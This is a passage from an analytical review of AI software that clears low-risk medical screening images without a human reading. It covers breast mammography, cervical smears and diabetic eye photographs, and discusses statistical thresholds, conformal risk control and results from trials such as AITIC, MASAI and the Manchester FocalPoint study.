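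The figures may not hold in a real screening programme. The mammograms came from nine earlier reader studies that had deliberately included many cancers, a practice known as enrichment. A quarter showed cancer and more than a quarter showed benign lesions. The workload reductions must describe the normal mammograms alone, because the published shares imply that only about a third of all the mammograms scored 5 or below. This matters little in screening, where nearly all mammograms are normal.

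The share of cancers the AI would clear is less certain to carry over to screening, because it depends on the kinds of cancer in the collection. About half of the mammograms came from clinical practice, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch, ultrasound or three-dimensional mammography, so these may barely show on an ordinary mammogram. Six radiologists read one low-scoring cancer, and none recalled it. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore think their figures may overstate how many screen-detected cancers the AI would clear.

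In screening data, the share of cancers given low scores has been both higher and lower than in the enriched collection. Lång and colleagues ran the same version of the AI on 9,581 Swedish screening mammograms. Scores of 1 to 5 covered 53% of the women and seven of the 68 screen-detected cancers, or 10.3%. In Norway, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports that scores of 1 to 5 covered 55.4% of 99,489 examinations but only 15 of 688 screen-detected cancers, or 2.2%. In the running example, these shares of cancers would mean 62 and 13 false clearances, compared with 42 from the enriched collection. Neither figure includes interval cancers.

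### How many cancers a safety claim needs

In the Swedish data, no cancer had a score of 1 or 2. This looks like perfect safety, but only 68 cancers had the chance to fall in that group. If the AI clears a share *m* of all cancers, the probability that it clears none of *n* independent cancers is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this probability drops to 5%, and for small *m* it is approximately

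upper bound = 3 / *n*

With 68 cancers, the bound is about 4.4%. The Swedish result is therefore consistent with the AI clearing up to 26 of the 600 cancers in the running example at this threshold.

To show that fewer than 1% of cancers score 1 or 2, a study needs about 300 cancers and no misses. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, that means 50,000 examinations. One miss raises the requirement to about 475 cancers, or 79,000 examinations, and two misses raise it to about 630 cancers. The enriched collection had 653 cancers, more than twice the minimum, but nine of them scored 1 or 2. The estimated share is 1.4%, which the published summary rounds to 1%. The data are consistent with a share between 0.6% and 2.6%.

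Even a good AI can easily fail such a test. If it truly clears 0.5% of cancers, the chance of no misses among 300 cancers is only 22%. To be likely to confirm a limit of 1%, a study must therefore include many more cancers or test an AI that almost never misses one. Researchers must also fix the threshold before they count misses. If they try many thresholds and report the highest one with no misses, they have used the same cancers to choose the threshold and to test it, so the 3/*n* bound no longer applies.

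### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold from a calibration set, a group of cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. The service sets the highest average loss it will accept, α. If the loss is 1 for each cancer that the AI clears and 0 for each that it defers, the method picks the highest clearance threshold that satisfies

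(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of cancers in the calibration set and *k* is the number that the threshold would clear. Adding 1 to both numbers is a correction for the limited sample. With 300 cancers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may clear two of them. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies unless it clears nothing.

The formula allows two misses where the 3/*n* bound allows none because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the average miss rate below 1% across many hypothetical services that each draw their own calibration set, but the rate at any one service may be higher. If no scores are tied, a threshold that clears two of 300 calibration cancers has about a 42% chance of clearing more than 1% of future ones.

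*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a stricter guarantee that the chosen threshold meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. One version starts with the strictest threshold, tests whether the data rule out a miss rate above the limit, and continues to the next threshold until one fails. Because the order is fixed in advance, testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee. With 300 cancers, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, only thresholds with no misses pass, which matches the simpler calculation.

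Both methods work with any AI. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. A poor AI will clear few cases. The guarantee does require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the two groups together would not change their joint probability.

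Much of the medical work applies these methods within an image. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) limits the share of lung nodules a model overlooks. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses a similar formula to limit the share of diseased pixels left out of an outline. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the limit into training, which reduced the false positive rate in tumour outlines by 23–42% on average while still limiting missed tumour. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) controls errors separately for different regions of an image, and cites uses in skin lesions, breast cancer diagnosis and heart tracings. The same approach could set separate thresholds for patient groups.

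*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to autonomous clearance, which either accepts the AI's decision on a retinal photograph or refers the photograph to a specialist. The paper counts a decision as unsafe if the AI wrongly called the photograph normal or abnormal, or missed a disease that was present. The researchers used 384 photographs to set a threshold at which unsafe acceptances should make up at most 5% of all photographs. On 640 test photographs from the same collection, the system accepted 37.7%, and unsafe acceptances made up 5.5% of all 640. Over repeated random splits, unsafe acceptances averaged 4.9%, within the limit, as the theory predicts.

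The 5% is a share of all photographs, so it understates the risk among the accepted ones, where about one decision in seven was unsafe. In breast screening, even an AI that cleared every woman would meet a 5% limit, because fewer than 5% of the women screened have cancer. The limit therefore has to apply to the share of diseased cases that the AI clears.

### Changes of site, scanner and software

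Sulman and colleagues applied their threshold, without retraining the AI, to photographs of a different population taken with different cameras. The AI's area under the curve for separating normal from abnormal fell from 0.97 to 0.66. The system referred 87.4% of the photographs, but unsafe acceptances still made up 6.8% of all photographs, above the 5% limit. More than half of the decisions it accepted were therefore unsafe. Some of these may be labelling errors, because the researchers derived the correct answers from short diagnostic keywords, but the guarantee clearly did not transfer to the new photographs.

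Poor images caused a similar failure. Severe blur raised the share of unsafe decisions to 72%, but the system's average risk estimate fell from 0.36 to 0.13, so it rated blurred photographs as safer than sharp ones. In the worst of several image-damage conditions, unsafe acceptances reached 53.1% of cases. A separate check that referred poor photographs before diagnosis cut the worst figure to 28.0%, still far above the limit.

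A new scanner can break the link between score and risk in the same way if its images differ in contrast or noise. So can a software update, because a threshold is a position on one version's scale. If an update lowers scores, the old threshold will clear more women, even if the new version ranks them better. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues recommend regular evaluation of new versions. By the time Lång and colleagues published their results on version 1.4.0 of the same AI, its developer had reached version 1.6.0.

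Resetting the threshold is easier after a software update than after a scanner change. After an update, the service can test the new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes, but it has no stored images from a new scanner. Within days of installing the scanner, it can see whether the clearance rate has changed, but a stable rate does not show that the AI clears the same share of cancers. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would need about a year to collect 300 cancers. Until then, it could have readers judge every mammogram from the new scanner and run the AI in a *silent trial*, where it scores live cases without affecting care.

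### The fair comparator and who should choose it

Choosing a clearance threshold requires comparing the whole divided workflow with current practice. Checking only that the AI makes no more mistakes than readers do can mislead, because readers' misses add to the AI's. Readers in the running example miss 20% of cancers. If the AI also cleared 20% of the 600 cancers, readers would see only 480 and, at their usual rate, find 384. Sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%. It would stay at 80% only if the AI cleared exactly the cancers that readers would have missed anyway.

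Almost any threshold can pass a looser statistical test. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether clearance lowered the radiologists' average area under the curve by more than 0.05. Every threshold up to a score of 8 passed. A threshold of 8 would clear about 80% of normal mammograms, and the researchers had already found that even a threshold of 5 clears 7% of cancers.

Some researchers count an AI's misses only among the cancers that radiologists would have found. AuntMinnie's *AI can be used to 'rule-out' breast cancer on mammography* quotes a study team that calls this "relative sensitivity": an AI may send only 97% of all cancers to readers but still send 100% of those that radiologists detect. Bernstein and colleagues similarly exclude 82 of the 223 cancers that the AI cleared at its highest threshold in the table, because the original radiologists had also missed them.

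This deduction is fair for judging whether clearance makes a programme worse, but it uses the original reader's performance as the standard. A second reader might have found some of the 82, so a European programme should compare the AI with its own double reading, including any consensus meeting. The deduction also makes an AI look safer where readers perform poorly. Where there are too few readers, the realistic alternative to the AI may be a late reading, so a service should also count the harm from delay.

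No calculation can settle how many missed cancers are acceptable. Lång and colleagues wrote that missing 10% "does not seem acceptable", but that the trade-off might still be considered because several of the cancers were slow-growing. Three of the seven missed cancers were small tumours with an excellent prognosis, but three others measured 20 millimetres. Bernstein and colleagues leave the limit to a policy decision based on patients' preferences, the law, staffing and tolerance of risk. They suggest that regulators might require no net increase in missed cancers, once local tests have shown how readers perform on the remaining cases.

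Suppliers gain from a high clearance rate and overstretched departments gain from fewer readings, but patients suffer the harm from false clearances. The body responsible for the screening programme is better placed to choose the threshold, provided that it consults the people it screens and publishes the trade-off it has accepted. In the running example, if readers would catch 60% of the cancers scoring 3 to 5, then for each cancer they would have found, clearing those scores saves about 1,400 double readings, or roughly 46 hours of radiologists' time, and avoids about 14 false alarms.

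## Cervical smears and diabetic eye photographs

US regulators first allowed software to clear cervical smears without a human reading in 1998, long before deep neural networks were used in medical imaging. A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb on a glass slide. Laboratory staff search it under a microscope for abnormal cells. If they find any, a biopsy can show whether the woman has cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN), an abnormal growth that may turn into cancer. Doctors usually treat CIN of grade 2 or worse, written CIN2+, so the false clearances that matter are those of women with CIN2+.

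### How AutoPap came to clear slides

The American company NeoPath first sold its AutoPap system as a check on human readers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in September 1995 for rescreening slides that staff had already read, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. A year later, an FDA advisory panel recommended against using it as the first reader and asked for prospective studies. After NeoPath submitted new data, the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

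Under the FDA's May 1998 approval, recorded in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk", and the approval covered only conventional smears, which staff spread directly onto the glass. According to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, the FDA extended the approval in 2001 to SurePath, a newer type of slide made from cells in liquid. AutoPap later became FocalPoint, a product of Becton Dickinson (BD).

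The software combined many measurements of the cells on a slide into a score and ranked the slides by it. It put the lowest-scoring slides in a "no further review" group, divided the rest into five groups, from group 1 (most likely to be abnormal) to group 5, and set aside slides with technical problems. The 25% limit capped the work that a laboratory could save but not the share of disease that the software might clear.

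### What the approval study measured

Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, compared two ways of screening the same slides. In the usual-practice arm, staff screened every slide and rescreened a random 10%. In the AutoPap arm, the system archived about 25% of slides as normal without human review. Staff read the remaining 75% with access to the ranking score, then reread the highest-ranking slides, about 15%. If the two arms disagreed about a slide, a further review established the correct answer.

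The AutoPap arm found more abnormal slides and had better specificity. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* puts the study at more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, while Citeline's *In Brief* says NeoPath submitted data from about 31,500. The smaller number may leave out slides the researchers excluded.

This was good evidence for the whole workflow but weak evidence for clearance. Rereading the most suspicious slides should find many more errors than rereading a random sample, and that gain could hide abnormalities missed among the archived slides. A laboratory could have made the same gain while still reading every slide. The further review covered only disagreements, so it could not find abnormal cells that both arms had missed.

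### The Manchester trial

A British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), later tested the clearance option against biopsy results. It used samples taken from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. Staff read 48,271 of the samples both manually and with one of two automated systems, FocalPoint or the ThinPrep Imaging System, and the worse result determined the woman's care. Women with clearly abnormal cells went for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Those with slight abnormalities were first tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancers, to decide whether they needed colposcopy.

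FocalPoint ranked 20,882 slides and marked 4,569 (21.9%) for no further review. These included 10 (3.1%) of the 321 slides from women with CIN2+. Six of the ten women had CIN2 and two had CIN3, the most advanced grade of CIN. One had a very early invasive cancer, and one had a glandular cancer or its precursor.

Eight of these ten slides came from outside routine screening, for example from colposcopy clinics.

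| | Routine slides | Other slides |
|---|---|---|
| Slides ranked | 17,231 | 3,651 |
| Clearance rate | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Slides with CIN2+ | 222 | 99 |
| CIN2+ cleared | 2 (0.9%) | 8 (8.1%) |

The software cleared almost the same share of routine and "high risk" slides, but it missed a nine times larger share of the disease in the "high risk" group. The FDA's exclusion of that group was therefore an important safety measure. Among routine slides, the software missed two cases of CIN2+, while clearing the same number of slides at random would have missed about 48. With only 222 cases, though, the true share missed by the software could be between 0.1% and 3.2%.

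The rankings also show what a laxer threshold would have done to the routine slides.

| Group | Slides | CIN2+ per 1,000 slides | Clearance rate if the software cleared this group and those above it in the table | Share of CIN2+ cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 0.5 | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| Group 5 | 2,910 | 3.1 | 38.6% | 5.0% |
| Group 4 | 2,745 | 4.4 | 54.5% | 10.4% |
| Group 3 | 2,717 | 7.4 | 70.3% | 19.4% |
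| Group 2 | 2,708 | 10.0 | 86.0% | 31.5% |
| Group 1 | 2,411 | 63.0 | 100% | 100% |

Staff read eight or nine slides an hour manually, so clearing the lowest group would save about 440 hours, or 220 hours for each case missed. Clearing group 5 as well would save another 340 hours but miss nine more cases, saving only 38 hours for each. Kitchener and colleagues also found that leaving the lowest group unread saved money. Reading those slides would be worthwhile only if the service were willing to pay at least £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+. That calculation included the riskier slides, so clearing only routine ones should be easier to justify.

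Women whose readings were all normal did not go for colposcopy, so the trial could not count most of the disease that both clearance and manual reading missed. It measured how much more disease clearance would miss than manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues recommended following women with cleared slides for three years to look for the uncounted disease.

The trial also tested a safeguard, a 90-second "rapid review" of cleared slides, which would take 114 hours for the whole cleared group. It flagged 26 slides, but none of these women turned out to have anything worse than CIN1, the mildest grade, so it found none of the ten cases. This casts doubt on an earlier evaluation by Bulgaresi and colleagues, summarised in the trial report, in which rapid review of 24,503 cleared slides found 31 suspicious ones. They estimated a negative predictive value of 99.99%, which is too high if rapid review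 misses most of the disease on cleared slides.

### Clearance did better than assistance

The trial's main purpose was to test a different use of the software. On slides that needed a reading, FocalPoint directed staff to ten areas likely to contain abnormal cells, and the ThinPrep system directed them to 22. Staff examined the whole slide only if they saw something suspicious there. They could read 60–80% more slides a day this way, but the method detected 8% less CIN2+ than manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it.

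To find out why, a panel re-examined 61 slides from women with CIN2+ that only the manual reading had correctly flagged. In 46 of them, the software had displayed the abnormal cells and the staff had misjudged them. In the other 15, the panel saw nothing abnormal in the displayed areas, and FocalPoint had marked six of these slides for no further review. Staff found guided reading more monotonous than manual reading, which may have dulled their attention. Some abnormal cells also lay at the edge of the displayed area, where they were easy to overlook.

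These results fit the argument by Rajpurkar and Topol that software and people may do better in separate roles. The comparison is uneven, however, because clearance involved only the slides the software ranked lowest, while people doing guided reading also had to deal with scanty samples and crowded groups of cells.

### What became of the option

The favourable result for clearance led England to adopt it. In July 2011, the supplier Source BioScience announced that the NHS screening programme had approved "no further review", according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011). Public Health England then issued guidance for laboratories, *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*. The government has since withdrawn it because the programme no longer uses the equipment.

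A change in the screening test probably removed most of the need for machines to clear slides. By December 2019, England had replaced examining cells with an HPV test as the first step for every woman, according to the *NHS cervical screening programme good practice guidance for sample takers*. Staff now look at cells mainly when the test finds the virus. Like clearance, a negative HPV test gives most women a final result without anyone reading a slide. The remaining slides come from women at higher risk, so fewer of them are safe to clear. Kitchener and colleagues had anticipated this possibility in 2011.

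BD still advertises the option to leave up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides unread. More recent AI for smears has tended to assist human readers instead. The FDA reviewed Hologic's Genius system, for example, as an aid to people who examine digital images of slides. However, *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, suggests that AI could rule out most normal slides. It found that human readers agreed with more than 99% of the AI's normal results, but this figure, like negative predictive value, can be high simply because most slides are normal.

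### Part-automated and fully automated eye screening

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can destroy sight before the person notices a problem, so screening programmes photograph the retina regularly. In Scotland, software called iGradingM separates photographs without disease from those that need a human grader. The graders judge how serious any disease is and whether the patient should see a specialist.

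This is part-automated grading, in which the software can clear patients but cannot refer them. In a fully automated service, the software would also make the referrals. An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose 10,000 people attend, and 400 of them have disease that needs a specialist. The software flags 95% of those with disease and 40% of those without it. Human graders, if the service uses them, recognise disease in 95% of the flagged patients who have it and wrongly refer 5% of the flagged patients without it.

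| | Fully automated | Part-automated |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the software clears | 5,780 | 5,780 |
| Of these, people with disease | 20 | 20 |
| People whose photographs a human grades | 0 | 4,220 |
| People referred to a specialist | 4,220 | 553 |
| Of these, people with disease | 380 | 361 |

Both services make the same false clearances. Full automation finds 19 more people with disease, because no grader overrules a correct flag, but it also sends 3,648 more people to a specialist unnecessarily. A fully automated service could raise the score needed for referral, but it would then miss more disease.

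Part-automation therefore makes sense when grading a photograph costs much less than a specialist appointment. Xie and colleagues (2020) compared the costs of part-automation, full automation and human grading in a model of Singapore's national programme, and found part-automation the cheapest. The result depends on labour costs and on the software's accuracy at the time. An AI with fewer false alarms would leave graders with less to correct, which would favour full automation.

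### Why these tasks suited clearance

Services that take smears and retinal photographs can control how their staff produce the images. Liquid-based slides are cleaner and more uniform than conventional smears, and FocalPoint set aside slides that it could not process properly. The FDA also approved the software for one type of slide at a time. RetinaGuard, the retinal system described earlier, shows why such limits matter, because it failed on blurred photographs and on photographs from unfamiliar cameras.

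The software also had a narrow task. AutoPap screened for cervical cancer and its precursors, and diabetic eye software screens for retinopathy. A laboratory that clears a smear by software alone misses little else that a human reader might have noticed. More can be missed in a retinal photograph, which can show other eye diseases.

Repeat screening gives a missed case another chance to be found before it does serious harm. At the time of the Manchester trial, England invited women for a smear every three years up to the age of 49 and every five years after that. The trial report cites a study by Troni and colleagues of 33,646 women with a normal result, of whom 30,658 returned for another smear. Those whose first smear had gone through AutoPap did not have a significantly higher rate of CIN2+ than those whose smear was read manually. If AutoPap screening had wrongly cleared many women, their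 rate should have been visibly higher, but the result covers the whole AutoPap workflow and not just the archived slides.

A later screen protects only people who attend it. In 2007–8, 78.6% of eligible women in England were up to date with cervical screening. A later screen also gives less protection if the same software misses the same feature again. One of the slides that FocalPoint cleared came from a woman who already had early invasive cancer, which the next screen would have been too late to prevent.

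## Breast screening trials

AITIC, which ran in Córdoba, Spain, is the breast screening trial that comes closest to autonomous clearance. It tested a strategy in which an AI system cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). As in the Manchester trial of cervical smears, the cleared cases also had a full human reading, so the researchers could see what clearance would have missed. MASAI in Sweden, PRAIM in Germany and GEMINI in Scotland also tested AI in screening but kept at least one human reader on every examination.

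### Two strategies for each examination

The Córdoba screening unit invites women aged 50 to 71 every two years. The trial covered 31,301 women who attended between March 2022 and January 2024 and agreed to take part. It excluded women with breast implants or signs of cancer, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

The AI was version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product that scores examinations from 1 to 10. In the AI strategy, examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the AI's output visible. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination independently, without AI and without needing to reach a consensus, according to the registry details in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. The unit must have followed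 up recalls from either strategy, because it confirmed cancers that only one of them had found.

In this paired design, each woman serves as her own control, so neither strategy can look better because it received more women with cancer by chance, as can happen when a trial splits women into two groups. The main results come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

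| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms, as a share of all women | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The researchers tested whether the AI strategy was *noninferior*, meaning no worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, here a relative 5%. Cancer detection easily met this standard, rising by 15.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 24.4%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate was noninferior too, but according to the paper's abstract it was "not noninferior". The abstract's figures support its conclusion, since recall rose by 14.8%, with a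 confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above the 5% margin.

The published rates imply 222 extra recalls and 30 extra cancers detected, or 7.4 recalls for each additional cancer. Standard reading needed 7.6 recalls per cancer, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as ordinary ones. Still, about 190 more women had false alarms.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, has a commercial interest in the result. Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, one of the trial's five authors, also led the 2019 study of 2,652 mammograms, in which some of the researchers worked for ScreenPoint. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* cites him as its source on how Transpara calculates its scores. In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint presents the trial as support for its approach, and also states that Transpara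 is a reading aid for doctors and that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

### The cancers each strategy missed

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, standard reading alone found 24, and the AI strategy alone found 54.

The strategy using Transpara's AI missed 24 cancers in total, according to OncoDaily. ScreenPoint Medical's account compares 54 cancers missed without Transpara to only 11 missed with it, because it leaves out 13 that went to radiologists, who passed them as normal despite the AI's support. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy, but by less.

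The right measure of clearance itself is the 11 cancers it missed as a share of the 198 that standard reading detected, which is 5.6%. The 54 cancers are the wrong comparison because radiologists found them with AI support. Clearing the same number of examinations at random would have missed about 126 of the 198, so the AI did far better than chance. In the running example, 5.6% would be about 27 of the 480 cancers that readers find.

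These 11 cancers were mostly subtle. For ten of them (91%), only one of the two standard readers had raised a suspicion, so an average reader working alone would have found about six. Clearing the same examinations would lose fewer detections in a country with single reading, such as the United States, than in a double-reading programme.

The count leaves out cancers that the AI cleared and both standard readers also missed. Some of these will appear later as interval cancers, but the paired design does not allow a comparison of interval cancer rates between the two strategies, because a cancer that only one strategy found was treated before it could become an interval cancer. Follow-up could still show how many interval cancers occurred in women with scores of 1 to 7, and so how much disease the cleared group contained. Those cancers would not count as extra harm compared with standard reading,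 which missed them too.

### Which effects came from clearance

Clearance can only remove detections and recalls, so all the extra detections and recalls in AITIC must have come from the radiologists' reading of the remaining 11,384 examinations.

| Step from standard reading to the AI strategy | Change in cancers detected | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | – | 198 |
| AI clears scores of 1 to 7 | −11 | 187 |
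| Radiologists with AI support pass cancers that standard reading found | −13 | 174 |
| Radiologists with AI support find cancers that standard reading missed | +54 | 228 |

If a service had used the AI only for clearance, and its radiologists had read the remaining examinations as they did in the standard strategy, it would have found 187 cancers, 5.6% fewer than standard reading. That loss exceeds the 5% margin, so clearance alone would have failed the trial's noninferiority test.

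If the service had used AI support but still had two radiologists read every examination, it would have found about 239 cancers, assuming the radiologists still recalled the 11 women after seeing a reassuring score. Compared with that, clearance saves 39,834 readings and misses 11 cancers. At one minute per reading, it saves about 60 hours of radiologists' time for each cancer missed.

The gain from support is less certain than it appears in the table. Any two pairs of radiologists will disagree about some examinations, so some of the 54 and some of the 13 reflect ordinary variation. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the difference of 41 is a better estimate of the real improvement than 54.

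Part of that improvement may also come from the mix of cases. Removing the examinations cleared by the AI raised the rate of known cancers from 8 per 1,000 in the whole trial to 21 per 1,000 among those left to radiologists, so the prevalence effect may have made radiologists more willing to recall women. In the AI strategy, radiologists raised a false alarm in 13.4% of the women in this remaining group in whom neither strategy found cancer. A rate of 11.7% would have kept the total number of false alarms at the standard level. AITIC introduced AI support and the changed mix of cases together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Having radiologists read the same deferred examinations without seeing the AI's output could separate the two effects.

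The separation matters for recalls too. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes a simulation on earlier Córdoba images that predicted fewer recalls, but AITIC found a net rise of 222. Clearance must have removed at least the 11 recalls that led to cancers, and probably many false alarms, so the supported reading must have added at least 233 recalls.

Some of the additional cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. The AI strategy detected 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more cancers in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Given the totals, these percentages imply 16 more invasive cancers and 14 more in situ. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such tumours early may spare women harsher treatment or save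 lives, but detection rates cannot distinguish these benefits from overdiagnosis.

### Different results on tomosynthesis

About 45% of the women had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays of the breast from several angles and combines them into images of thin slices, and the others had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. The registry entry describes the assignment to each type of imaging as random, so the two groups should have been similar. Only the reduction in readings was similar across both types, although Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* calls the trial's results consistent across them.

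| | Two-dimensional mammograms | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Clearance rate | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Cancers that the AI cleared and standard reading found | 2 | 9 |
| The same, per 1,000 cleared examinations | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Net change in cancers detected | about +28 | about +2 |
| Net change in recalls | about +225 | close to 0 |

Nearly all of the extra cancers detected and extra recalls came from two-dimensional mammograms. Cancer detection with tomosynthesis stayed stable because the AI missed nine cancers in the examinations it cleared, while radiologists reading with AI support found about 11 more. A service that used AI to clear tomosynthesis examinations but gave its radiologists no AI support would have missed the nine cancers without finding the additional 11 or so.

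The AI may be worse at recognising cancer on tomosynthesis, or human readers may be better at it. Topol notes in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* that tomosynthesis detects more cancers than two-dimensional mammography. If the standard readers saw more of the subtle cancers on tomosynthesis, they would also have exposed more of the AI's false clearances. On two-dimensional images, a cancer that the AI cleared and both readers missed would not be counted as a false clearance.

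The cost rule described earlier favours clearance for two-dimensional mammograms but not for tomosynthesis. Under that rule, finding a cancer is worth 111 false alarms, and a double reading is worth at most 1/30 of a false alarm. On two-dimensional mammograms, the two missed cancers equal 222 false alarms and the saved readings at most 359. On tomosynthesis, the nine missed cancers equal 999 and the saved readings at most 305. To close that gap, clearance would have to avoid false alarms in 7.6% of the cleared women, well above the 4.2% false alarm rate in the whole programme. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, which would raise the value of the saved readings somewhat. There were only 11 missed cancers in total, so a few more or fewer could change either result.

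Allegretto reports that the researchers called for more work on AI in tomosynthesis. The trial also took place in one unit, with equipment from one manufacturer, Hologic. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) describe in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* how the unit introduced AI support for double reading a year before the trial began. The radiologists were therefore probably used to AI already, and readers without that experience might use its output differently.

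### Trials with a human reader on every examination

The other three studies involved more cancers or stronger comparisons than AITIC, but none of them left an examination without a human reader.

| Study | Who was compared | Women | Human readers on the lowest-risk examinations | Change in readings | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC | Each woman under both strategies | 31,301 | None in the AI strategy | −63.6% | 6.3 to 7.3 |
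| MASAI | Two randomly assigned groups | 105,915 | One | −44.3% | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| PRAIM | Two groups, according to whether radiologists had used the AI | About 461,800 | Two | None by design | 17.6% higher with AI |
| GEMINI | Each woman with and without AI | 10,889 | Two in the live service, one in the simulations | −31% (simulated) | 9.7 to 10.7 |

#### MASAI

MASAI is the only one of the four with random assignment and published interval cancer rates. It ran at four Swedish sites and used the same version of Transpara as AITIC. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw every score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could see marks on suspicious areas, but only after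 reading the images without the marks. The control group had standard double reading without AI.

In the first 80,033 women, this procedure reduced the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, by 44.3%. The full trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). During two years of follow-up, 82 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000) had an interval cancer.

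ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result narrowly met the trial's requirement, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 against 59, and fewer large ones, 38 against 48. By a simple calculation, chance could explain each of these differences.

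Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Interval cancers fell by only 11, far less than expected if all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced only at a later screen, or never. The reported rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, can't distinguish between these possibilities, because overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, where the AI group should have fewer cancers if the first round just found them earlier.

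MASAI provides reassurance about replacing one of two readers, but not about autonomous clearance. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the range that AITIC cleared. That radiologist may have found cancers among them, so the overall interval cancer rate does not show what would have happened without that reading. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the full results, said in a statement quoted by ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, since the procedure needs at least one radiologist.

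Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the AI on the examinations of MASAI's control group (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, a headline that reverses the actual result). This analysis could show how many cancers double reading detected at scores of 1 to 7, and how many interval cancers followed at those scores. It would repeat AITIC's test of clearance on more than 50,000 women and add the follow-up that AITIC lacks, but only for two-dimensional mammograms.

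#### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study was much larger, but it did not assign women to AI at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) reports on women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and it was counted in the AI group if at least one of them had used the AI. If either radiologist found the images suspicious, the case went to a consensus conference.

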